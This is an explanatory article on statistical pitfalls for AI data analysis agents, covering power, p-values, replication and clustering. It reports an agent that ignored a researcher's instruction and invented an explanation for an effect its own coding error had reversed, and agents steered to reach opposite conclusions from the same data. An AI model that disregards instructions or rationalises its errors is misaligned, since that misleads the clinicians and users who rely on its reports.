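# How Data Analysis Agents Should Handle Small Samples and Underpowered Statistical Claims

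## Data analysis agents and the statistics behind a claim

A data analysis agent is an AI model that takes a dataset and a question, writes and runs code over several steps, and reports a conclusion. Its user might be a doctor with a spreadsheet of patient records or a manager with a year of sales figures, and often no statistician checks the work before someone acts on it. Sometimes there are too few data to answer the question. Most datasets also allow many reasonable analyses, so an analyst who tries enough of them will often find something striking that isn't real. Both problems affected peer-reviewed work by trained researchers for decades. Most of the statistics an agent needs here is therefore older than agents themselves, though agents are new in that they finish an analysis in minutes, cost very little and write well.

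### From question to report

An agent analyzes data in roughly the same stages as a person. It opens the file and checks how many rows there are, what each column holds, and what is missing. It cleans the data by deciding how to handle impossible or missing values and which cases to include in the analysis. Then it chooses a statistical model, runs a test, and writes up a conclusion.

Users can leave nearly all of this unspecified. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had many agents separately test the same hypothesis. Each agent received the hypothesis, the data and the quantity to estimate, then decided for itself how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which variables to adjust for and which estimation method to use. It had at most an hour to return working code, a p-value, a written report and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported", where "not supported" also covered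 inconclusive evidence.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital tested how well an agent manages each stage. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes under treatment for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. They also had the original study's code, so they could compare the agent's numbers with a reference. In nine of the 27 runs, they asked the agent only for research questions. In another nine it wrote an analysis plan and carried it out, and in the last nine it carried out the researchers' plan.

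The agent did well in the early stages. Two graders gave its 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, though only 3.0 for novelty. The agent named the right methods, Kaplan–Meier curves and Cox regression, in all nine of its plans. Kaplan–Meier curves estimate the share of patients who have reached an outcome by a given time, and Cox regression estimates how much a factor speeds up or slows down that outcome. The Kaplan–Meier results barely varied across the 17 analyses that finished.

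The errors came in the code the agent wrote after planning. Seven of the nine runs that followed the agent's own plan analysed 5,794 eyes, while the reference had 5,978. The researchers traced the missing 184 to a boundary rule, the sort of slip that turns "at least" into "more than", which produced no error message. A detailed plan from the researchers fixed most of this, but the agent ignored one of its instructions. The plan said to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why, yet the agent included it. In four of the eight runs that finished, the estimated effect of a patient's starting eyesight was between 1.22 and 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the reference. A good plan also didn't guarantee good code. The agent's two best plans led to the worst results, although with nine plans that could easily be chance.

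The agent also never tested, without being asked, whether its data met a key assumption of Cox regression, that a factor's effect on the rate stays constant over time. Several variables did not meet it. The published analysis had the same flaw, so agreement with that analysis is an imperfect standard. When the researchers asked for diagnostics, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so it could do the check but relied on the user knowing to ask. With 7,802 eyes, the study had plenty of data and is not direct evidence about small samples. But working out whether a sample is big enough is the same kind of check, since it takes a few lines of code that nothing forces an agent to run.

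The figures in the write-ups nearly always matched the output of the code. Of 17 narrative summaries, eight satisfied the reviewing clinician on every criterion, seven had a minor issue, and two could have misled a doctor. One of those two declared a drug superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference. In the other, a coding error reversed an effect, so that patients who started with better sight appeared to lose it sooner. The agent called this paradoxical and supplied an explanation. Reading the plan or the summary alone would have caught little of this, so an expert has to read the model formula, the rules for who is in the sample and the assumption checks, and check whether the conclusion makes medical sense.

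### The terms, in one small trial

Suppose a clinic tests a blood pressure drug on 40 people, giving 20 the drug and 20 a placebo. At the end, the drug group's average pressure is 5 points lower than the placebo group's. Within each group, readings have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of people fall within 10 points of their group's average.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that there is no effect, which here means that the drug does nothing and the 5-point gap reflects who happened to land in which group. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and the model's assumptions held. The standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12 here, so if the drug did nothing, about one trial in eight would show a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically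 significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For this trial, the interval runs from a 1.4-point rise in pressure to an 11.4-point fall, so the data are compatible with both a useless drug and a very good one.

A *false positive* is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. With a significance threshold of 0.05, 5% of trials of useless drugs produce one. A *false negative* is a result that misses a real effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. If the drug truly lowers pressure by 5 points, a trial with 20 people in each group will reach significance only about a third of the time. Statisticians call a study *underpowered* when it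 has a low probability of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, so this trial is badly underpowered if a 5-point drop matters to patients.

### What a p-value does not say

People misread p-values so often that in 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) took a position on a specific matter of statistical practice for the first time. Wasserstein and Lazar introduced *The ASA Statement on p-Values* by admitting that nothing in it was new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, "to little avail".

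People most often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data. Some arithmetic with the blood pressure trial shows why this is wrong. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such trials on 1,000 different drugs, of which 100 lower pressure by 5 points and 900 do nothing. About 34 of the working drugs will reach significance, and so will about 45 of the useless ones (5% of 900). More than half of the company's significant findings are then false, even though each has a p-value under 0.05. That share depends on what fraction of the drugs work and how much power the trials have, and the p-value accounts for neither.

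A p-value also doesn't measure how large or important an effect is. If the same trial had 200 people in each group and found the same gap of 5 points, the p-value would drop from 0.12 to about one in a million, because the estimate would be more precise, not because the drug worked any better. Nor is a large p-value evidence that there is no effect. An agent that reports the 40-person trial as "the drug had no effect" has made a mistake, since the interval extends to a fall of 11 points.

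Two more of the ASA's principles affect how an agent should report results. The first is that conclusions and decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, because a claim does not become true when the p-value drops from 0.051 to 0.049. The second is that running several analyses and reporting only the significant ones makes the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The ASA asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. The ASA kept the statement simple by not discussing power, so an agent that followed it exactly would still have no rule for deciding when a sample is too small.

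### The replication crisis

These problems affect published research. In the 2010s, researchers began repeating published studies in large numbers, and many of the findings did not replicate. People called this the replication crisis.

The best-known early test came from psychology. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008, using the original materials where it could and consulting the original researchers. Ninety-seven of the originals had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant, but 35 (36%) were. The average effect size, measured as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.403 in the originals to 0.197 in the repeats.

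A far larger effort, SCORE, reported its results in April 2026, with the main ones in three *Nature* papers. The programme, which had funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, drew on claims from 3,900 papers published in social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

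Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, used new data to test claims from 164 papers. By the usual standard, which requires a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. About 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern, and the rest gave no clear result. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Other reasonable definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so "about half" is a fair but rough summary.

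A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, as Tyner and colleagues stress. Their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the originals had reported. But a study with the median replication's sample size of 545 would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. The replications could themselves be somewhat underpowered, because the published effects used to plan them were too big.

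Another paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether different analysts reach the same result from the same data. At least five analysts per claim independently reanalysed the original data for one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect to within 0.05 standard deviations, a strict test. The conclusions held up better, with 74% of the reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% finding the opposite.

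In the remaining paper, researchers looked at 600 papers and could obtain data for only 24% of them. They tested 143 papers by repeating the same analysis on the same data, and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of those.

Tyner and colleagues list the usual explanations for so many failures, including unreliable measurements, unpublished negative results, and a journal system that favours significant findings. They did not test which of these mattered most. Small samples and flexible analysis matter most for an agent that has to report on a fixed dataset. Estimates from small samples vary widely, and if only the significant ones get attention, those will overstate the effect. Flexible analysis is a problem even in larger samples, because an analyst with many defensible choices can reach significance through them, sometimes without noticing that there was a choice.

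### What changes when an agent does the analysis

A finance study in which 164 human research teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data took about 27 person-years of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) followed its design with 150 agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each agent went through three rounds, for 450 runs in all, and each run covered six hypotheses and a written report. The runs took about 25 hours and cost $1,558 in total, or roughly $3.50 each.

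Simpler jobs cost less. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on answering questions from scanned financial records. Attempts by three leading models cost between $0.62 and $2.45 each and took roughly 7 to 18 minutes. Looking up figures is different from testing hypotheses, so these numbers indicate only the rough scale of cost and time for a statistical analysis.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that human time used to limit how many plausible analyses people could produce. Twenty took weeks, and reviewers could more or less keep up. To show how weak that limit has become, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link, and required both to make defensible choices. The first reported that depression scores fell by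 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported a change of essentially zero, with a p-value of 0.855.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the effect the first agent found. That effect, though statistically significant, is less than a twentieth of a point on a questionnaire that goes up to 27. A reader with only one of the two reports would have had a hard time seeing either the imprecision or how small the effect was.

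Good writing makes a flawed analysis harder to spot. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer dataset in which a few extreme tumours make two measurements look linked. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, flagged the extreme values but still ran an ordinary linear regression, then wrote a fluent report of a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which a few extreme values barely affect, found nothing significant. Across 425 tasks with expert-checked answers, the same model reached the right conclusion 92.9% of the time on the easy tasks and 58.3% on the hard ones. Each conclusion was a yes or a no, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

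Wasserstein and Lazar quote the statistician Jeff Leek, who argued in 2014 that the real problem was that most people who analyse data lack proper training. Agents let many more such people produce an analysis, and they remove some of the clues, such as clumsy code or a garbled write-up, that used to make readers suspicious. But their low price helps people who check claims too. Gao and Xiao also had agents work through the defensible alternative analyses of ten published studies for tens of dollars per paper, which almost nobody could afford to do by hand.

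## Working out what a sample of a given size can show

An agent should work out what its data can show before it tests anything, because once it has a result it can easily settle on an effect size that makes the result look good. The agent needs to know how many independent units there are, how much the outcome varies between them, and how small an effect would still matter to the user. From these it can calculate the study's power and the smallest effect the study would probably detect.

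The blood pressure trial had 20 people on the drug, 20 on a placebo and a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose this time that the drug really lowers pressure by 3 points. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation so that they can compare studies with different scales. Here, that gives a standardised effect of 0.3.

### Counting units instead of rows

The sample size is often smaller than the number of rows in a file. If the clinic measures each of its 40 patients ten times, the file has 400 rows, but only 40 people took the drug or the placebo. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that a researcher can independently assign to a treatment, and the sample size is the number of those units. The same problem arises in non-randomised data when rows share an influence, as with pupils who have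 the same teacher or weekly sales from the same shop.

*Pseudoreplication* means treating related measurements as independent units in an analysis. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed published experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Although regulators have clear guidelines on what to count in such designs, 46% of the studies had pseudoreplication, only 22% replicated the right unit, and the rest reported too little to tell. An agent that has only a table may have even less information. It should look for repeated patient numbers, dates or site names, and ask the user if it can't tell what a row represents.

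### Choosing an effect size

Power depends on the size of the effect, so an agent has to choose an effect size to calculate it. The usual choice is the smallest effect of interest, which in medicine is called the minimal clinically important difference. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, says that researchers must set it in the trial's analysis plan before they collect data. In a trial of deaths from heart disease, for example, a 5% relative reduction would generally not change what doctors do, while a 20% reduction would. An agent usually starts work after the data have been collected, but it can still set the effect size before it sees the result. The user normally knows better than the agent what difference would change a decision, so the agent should ask. If the user doesn't answer, the agent can report power for several effect sizes.

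In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) object to calculating power for the smallest effect that would matter. That effect may be far larger than any that is likely to exist, so a study with plenty of power to detect it may have almost none to detect the real one. They would take the effect size from outside evidence, such as a review of earlier studies, allowing for the tendency of published effects to be too large. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), Lakens and colleagues disagree because they think researchers shouldn't be interested in detecting effects too small to matter.

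Power at the smallest effect of interest indicates whether the data could settle the user's question. If the result turns out significant, the agent also needs a realistic effect size to judge how far to trust the estimate.

### Power and the smallest detectable effect

The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a study's estimate typically lands from the true value. For two groups of n people each, with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error s is:

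s = σ × √(2/n)

In the example this is 10 × √(2/20), or 3.16 points. A result is significant at the 0.05 level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the trial needs to show a gap of at least 6.2 points. If the true effect is D, then:

power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)] + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The part in square brackets is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the last term is the chance of one in the wrong direction. With a true drop of 3 points, these chances are 15.6% and 0.2%, so the trial's power is about 16%.

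An agent can also run the calculation backwards, to find the smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × s

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. If the true effect lies 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance threshold, 80% of estimates will land past the threshold. For this trial the answer is 8.9 points, or 0.89 standard deviations, which is about three times what the drug really does. To find out how many people a trial would need in each group to detect a standardised effect δ with 80% power, the formula becomes:

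n = 2 × (2.8/δ)²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. These formulas assume that the standard deviation is known exactly. Calculations based on the t-test, which account for estimating it from the sample, give a power of 15%, a detectable effect of 0.91 and 176 people per group. The formulas therefore slightly overstate what a sample can show, and the error grows as groups shrink.

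The required sample size is very sensitive to the effect size. If the drug lowered pressure by 5 points instead of 3, about 63 people per group would be enough.

The 80% target is only a convention. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current Sample Size Conventions*, argues that no blanket rule can label studies below it as inadequate, and that a focus on power neglects the estimates and confidence intervals that are the main product of a finished study. Researchers studying a rare disease may never be able to recruit 350 patients, and 40 are better than none. So an agent that finds 16% power should usually still run the analysis, but with power that low, a non-significant result will be almost worthless as evidence against the drug.

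### When rows come in clusters

If rows come in groups that resemble each other, the standard error has to grow. The correction is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of rows in each cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which ranges from 0 (rows in the same cluster are no more alike than rows in different clusters) to 1 (rows in the same cluster are identical). *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of classes of 20 with a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs almost twice as many students as one that assigns students individually. If clusters differ in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size when they differ little and the largest size to be cautious.

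Readings from one person are much more alike than students in one class. Suppose the clinic takes ten readings from each of its 40 patients and the correlation between readings from the same patient is 0.7. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7, or 7.3. The standard error, with n now counting rows per group, is:

s = σ × √(2 × design effect / n)

An agent that ignored the clustering would treat the trial as having 200 independent readings per group and get a standard error of 1 point, when the correct figure is 2.7. A gap of 3 points would have a p-value of 0.003 in the wrong analysis and 0.27 in the right one. Across many trials of drugs with no effect, the wrong analysis would produce a significant result nearly half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

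The extra readings help slightly because they make each patient's average more precise. With them, the power to detect a 3-point drop rises from 16% to 20%. Taking even more readings from the same 40 people could not raise the power above 21%, but adding people would.

The simplest safe analysis is to average each patient's readings and compare the 40 averages. More complex methods, such as cluster-robust standard errors, keep all the rows and adjust for the clustering. Ordinary cluster-robust standard errors need many clusters to work well. When there are few clusters, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends bias-corrected versions or a sensitivity analysis. Lin writes about experiments on AI models, where researchers can easily generate thousands of answers from one model and mistake them for thousands of participants.

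### What a significant result from a small sample is worth

Gelman and Carlin explain why low power matters even more once a result comes out significant. They imagine repeating the study many times with the same design and ask what the significant results would look like.

In the blood pressure trial, the estimates would scatter around the true drop of 3 points with a standard error of 3.16. Only estimates beyond 6.2 points would be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least twice the true drop. Their average size would be about 7.8 points, or 2.6 times the true drop. Gelman and Carlin call this multiple the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. In a trial with 80% power, significant estimates would overstate the effect by only about 12% on average.

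The trial can also get the direction wrong. In about 0.2% of repeats, it would show a statistically significant *rise* in pressure. Since only 16% of repeats are significant, roughly 1% of the significant results have the wrong sign. This is called a sign error, or Type S error, and the risk is minor here. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below 10%.

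Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect being studied. Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, which was still far too small for its question. It reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on what affects the sex of children had generally found differences of about 1 point or less in the share of girls. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the difference about eightfold. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result would have a roughly 40% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the difference roughly 25-fold.

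These calculations all depend on an assumed true effect, which critics dislike. Lakens and colleagues point out that a sceptic can always assume a smaller effect, so the calculation will almost never vindicate a finding that somebody already doubts. They prefer to report the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, 6.2 points in the example, because it doesn't require guessing the true effect. They accept that exaggeration and sign errors are useful for teaching and for discussing studies that didn't follow good research practices.

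Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, suggested that Gelman had stopped recommending the calculations, and Gelman replied that he still did. He seldom needs them in his own work because he rarely selects results for being significant, and that selection causes the exaggeration. An agent can avoid much of the problem the same way, by reporting the estimate and its interval whether or not the result is significant. When it reports a significant effect from a small sample, the 6.2-point threshold is the safer default to mention, and the exaggeration ratio is worth adding if there is decent outside evidence about the likely effect.

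### The chance that a significant finding is true

Low power also makes a significant finding less likely to be real in the first place. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived this chance from the power of the study, the significance threshold and the prior, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Take the company with 1,000 drugs again. If the 100 that work lower pressure by 3 points instead of 5, trials with 16% power will detect 16 of them, alongside the 45 false positives from the useless ones. Of the 61 significant findings, 16 are true, or 26%. With 80% power there would be 80 true findings against the same 45 false ones, or 64%. In general:

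chance that a finding is true = (power × prior) / [power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior)]

Ioannidis writes the prior as odds, so a prior of 10% appears in that version as 1/9. The results are the same.

Here is how the example changes as the groups grow. The last column assumes that 10% of the drugs work.

| People per group | Power to detect a 3-point drop | Drop detectable with 80% power | Average overstatement if significant | Chance a significant finding is true |
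|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 8.9 points | 2.6 times | 26% |
| 50 | 32% | 5.6 points | 1.7 times | 42% |
| 100 | 56% | 4.0 points | 1.3 times | 56% |
| 175 | 80% | 3.0 points | 1.1 times | 64% |

The prior is the weak point, because the dataset contains no information about it. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* objects to the common assumption of 10%, which implies that scientists guess wrong nine times out of ten. If 55% of their hypotheses are true and their studies have 80% power, only about 5% of significant findings are false. The objection is reasonable, but in small studies with 16% power, the same 55% prior would still leave about a fifth of significant findings false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* adds that testing better hypotheses can help as much as raising power. At 30% power, raising the prior from 10% to 40% increases the chance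 that a significant finding is true from 40% to 80%.

Critics have also complained that the model treats every hypothesis as either true or false, when real effects vary in size. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated studies whose true effects varied continuously, and counted a finding as true if the effect exceeded a minimum size. Their results broadly agreed with Ioannidis's formula. For an underpowered exploratory study, the formula gave a 12% chance that a finding was true, and the simulations gave 12% to 14%. For a well-powered trial, the chance fell from 85% to as low as 76%, because many effects were just under the minimum.

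The formula also assumes that the agent ran one analysis and reported it. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the share of results that would have been negative but end up reported as positive. If that share is 10%, the 26% in the example drops to 16%, which is one reason it matters whether the agent searched among several analyses.

An agent will rarely know the prior well enough to give a single number for it. But it can distinguish a drug that succeeded in two earlier trials from a correlation it found while searching 60 columns, and it can show the user what each prior implies.

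### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that calculating power after the result is in, using the observed effect, adds no new information, because the p-value completely determines this "observed power." Some statistical packages print it automatically. In the version of the trial where the observed gap was 5 points and the p-value was 0.12, observed power is about a third. Any comparable test with a p-value of 0.12 would give almost the same figure, whether it had 40 participants or 40,000. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%.

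A non-significant result therefore nearly always comes with low observed power. If power was calculated from the observed effect, the statement "the effect was not significant, but the study had low power" only restates the p-value. Some researchers have made the worse mistake of arguing that the null hypothesis is probably true when a result isn't significant despite fairly high observed power. Of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value, and therefore provides stronger evidence against the null.

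A power calculation is flawed when it takes its effect size from the study's own results, but doing the calculation after data collection is not itself a problem. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) warns against extending the criticism to every power calculation made after data collection. Gelman and Carlin recommend such calculations, as long as the effect size comes from outside the study.

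Hoenig and Heisey describe a subtler mistake that an agent following the steps above could easily make, which is using a trial's power to rule out effects after it finds nothing significant. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.9 points and close to a 90% chance of detecting one of 10 points, and it found nothing significant. The data are still compatible with the drug lowering pressure by 10 points, because the confidence interval ran up to 11.4. Power describes what a design was likely to find. Once the result is in, the interval shows which effects remain plausible, and the agent should use it to choose between a finding, a null result and no conclusion.

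### Other ways small samples fail

Low power is at least predictable. Small samples can also break the method itself, so that the p-value or the interval is wrong.

Many standard tests rely on approximations that become accurate only as samples grow. Suppose four of the 20 people on the drug report dizziness and none of the 20 on the placebo do. The ordinary chi-squared test, which compares counts between groups, gives a p-value of 0.035. Fisher's exact test, which directly calculates the probability of each possible split of the four cases between the groups, gives 0.11. Approximate confidence intervals can be more obviously wrong. If none of the 20 people on the drug has a stroke, the simplest textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 0%, as if strokes were impossible, while an exact interval goes up to 17%.

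Exact tests are the right tool for small counts, and they take an agent no extra effort. They tend to be somewhat cautious, with a false positive rate below the stated 5%. But they can't make up for missing evidence. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the six people to the groups, so a two-sided exact test comparing the groups can't produce a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

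A single data point can also decide the result. If a nurse types 230 instead of 130 for one patient in a group of 20, the group's average rises by 5 points, as much as the whole gap in the original trial. In a group of 2,000, the same error would raise the average by 0.05 points. A quick check is to rerun the analysis 40 times, leaving out a different person each time, and see whether the conclusion holds. If it doesn't, the agent should report that and should not quietly delete the patient whose removal changes the conclusion. Rank-based tests, like the one that overturned the tumour finding in the *Fisher-R1* example, limit how much any one value can affect the result.

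Models with many variables can also fail by *overfitting*, which means they match the accidents of the sample and do badly on new people. With 40 people, a regression that predicts blood pressure from ten columns of random numbers will explain about 26% of the variation on average, and one with 39 such columns will usually fit the data perfectly. Testing the model on people it wasn't fitted to exposes the problem, though with 40 people the test is itself very noisy.

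*Shrinkage* methods reduce overfitting by pulling estimates towards zero unless the data strongly support them. They often improve predictions from small samples, but they deliberately bias the estimates, and ordinary p-values no longer apply. The agent also has to choose how much to shrink the estimates, and a small sample gives it little basis for that choice.

Bayesian analysis does something similar explicitly, by combining the data with an *informative prior*, a statement of which effects were plausible beforehand. Suppose the trial gives one of its typical significant estimates, a drop of 7.8 points. If earlier research on similar drugs suggests effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined estimate is a drop of 3.7 points, close to the true 3, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.6 to a drop of 8.0. The improvement comes almost entirely from the earlier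 research, because a vaguer prior with a standard deviation of 10 points would leave the estimate at 7.1.

Tanboga recommends trying at least three priors, including a sceptical and an optimistic one. If the conclusion is the same under all of them, it comes from the data rather than the choice of prior. With 20 people per group, the conclusion will often change with the prior, which means it depends on what the user already believed. No prior or penalty can fix an unrepresentative sample or make ten readings from one patient as informative as readings from ten patients.

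### How well models do this

The arithmetic is not hard for language models. In *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, Sebo and Wang (2025) gave 24 textbook problems to two versions of ChatGPT, twice each, in early 2025. GPT-4o's answers were off by about 3% on average, and those of the older GPT-4 by 4% to 5%. GPT-4o got nine or ten of the 24 exactly right in each round. The largest error was an answer of 24 people when the correct number was 19. GPT-4 had answered 17 to the same question two days earlier.

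Wrong answers were more often too low than too high, by 16 to 4 in GPT-4's first round. Many were one person short per group, such as 23 instead of 24, as expected if a model used the normal approximation where the reference used the t-test. These models are now well out of date, and an agent that runs code can call a standard power function. The problems also supplied every input, so they tested whether a model could apply a formula but not whether it could choose an effect size, which is harder.

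PowerGPT connects a language model to statistical software. It asks users about their study, suggests a test, proposes an effect size if they can't name one, and runs the calculation. In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36 people at two American universities to solve eight problems with either PowerGPT or traditional methods, and 35 responded. Among completed answers, the PowerGPT group got 94.1% of sample sizes right, compared with 55.4% for the other group. The PowerGPT group also took less time, at 4.0 minutes per question compared with 9.3 for the other group.

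The trial's reported percentages match totals of 136 and 144 answers, eight from each person, so the significance tests appear to have treated the answers as independent when they came from 35 people. Even if each person's eight answers were perfectly correlated, which would give a design effect of 8, the difference between the groups would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. A more serious limitation is that the comparison group could use textbooks, software and Google but no AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that PowerGPT beats working without AI, but not that it beats an ordinary chatbot.

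Using sample size as a reason for caution is a different skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models differ much more in how reliably they apply statistical reasoning than in which concepts they mention, so a model that can define statistical power may still fail to apply it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 about an invented experiment in which people accepted or refused bets on a coin toss. Depending on the session, these people had either mostly avoided losses or mostly gone for gains. The prompt described the experiment as either "very large", with 10,583 people, or "very small", with 43. The researchers then asked the models which bets they themselves would take.

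GPT-4o and Qwen both copied the behavior reported to them, and the size of the experiment made almost no difference. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.26 times as heavily as gains when the experiment had 10,583 people and 1.22 times when it had 43. Qwen's figure was 1.74 in both cases. Yet if 60% of 43 people refuse a bet, the 95% interval for the population runs from about 45% to 75%, so that sample is too small to show that most people would refuse. With 10,583 people, the interval is less than 2 points wide.

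This is only indirect evidence about data analysis. The researchers asked the models for a preference, not an estimate, and it isn't obvious how much less a model should copy 43 people than 10,583. Both models are also old. But the prompt stated the sample size and called it very small, and an agent working from a spreadsheet usually has less help than that.

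## Choosing between a finding, a null result and no conclusion

An agent has to turn its estimate and confidence interval into an answer, and users tend to expect a yes or a no. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* could only answer "supported" or "not supported", so they would have given the same label to a study showing that a drug has no useful effect and a study too small to show whether it does. A clinic should drop the drug in the first case, but in the second it might be dropping a drug that works.

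Suppose the clinic repeats its blood pressure trial, again with 20 people per group, and the drug group's average comes out 4.5 points lower. The standardised effect is 0.45, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 and a p-value of 0.16. That interval runs from a 2-point rise to an 11-point fall. Before anyone saw the result, the clinic's doctors told the agent they would not use a drug that lowers pressure by less than 3 points, so the smallest effect of interest is 0.3.

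### A rule with three verdicts

The agent compares the interval with zero and with the smallest effect of interest, here 0.3 in either direction. If the interval excludes zero, the data support an effect. If it lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, any effect is too small to matter. If both are true, the effect is real but too small to matter. If the interval includes zero and extends past either limit, the result is inconclusive.

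| 95% interval | Verdict | What the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.9 | Supported | The drug lowers pressure by enough to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | Supported, size uncertain | The drug lowers pressure, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | Too small to matter | The drug lowers pressure slightly, by less than the doctors care about |
| −0.15 to 0.20 | Too small to matter | Any effect, good or bad, is too small to matter |
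| −0.2 to 1.1 | Inconclusive | The drug may do nothing or may work very well |

The clinic's trial belongs in the bottom row. Even calling the result "a promising trend" would be too strong, because the interval is compatible with both a useless drug and an excellent one.

A p-value can't distinguish a null result from no conclusion. Tanboga illustrates this with invented drug trials that report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients die in two groups (below 1 favours the drug). A trial with 400 patients has a p-value of 0.18 and an interval from 0.52 to 1.18. Another with 8,000 patients has a p-value of 0.22 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Despite the similar p-values, the small trial is compatible with the drug cutting the death rate by almost half, while the large one rules out any reduction above 13%. Researchers often miss the difference. In a 2019 survey that Tanboga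 cites, more than half of non-significant trials had abstracts reporting "no difference" or "no benefit".

Sometimes the user only needs to rule out a benefit large enough to matter. If the interval ran from −0.5 to 0.2, the drug could still be harmful, but the clinic would know that it isn't worth buying. A clinic that wants to switch patients to a cheaper version of a drug has to rule out harm as well. Tanboga calls the first result "negative" and the second "neutral". The rule above is a simpler version of Tanboga's scheme, which has six labels.

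An agent that followed that scheme literally would run into two problems. The scheme has no label for an effect that is significant but too small to matter, which is a common result in large datasets. The first vitamin D analysis in Fa and Culjak's experiment found such an effect, 0.045 points on a 27-point scale. Tanboga also labels a hazard ratio between 0.85 and 1.07 "negative" because some harm remains possible, but the same guide elsewhere suggests a harm limit of 1.25, which would make the result "neutral". An agent should write down both limits before it looks at the interval.

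### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

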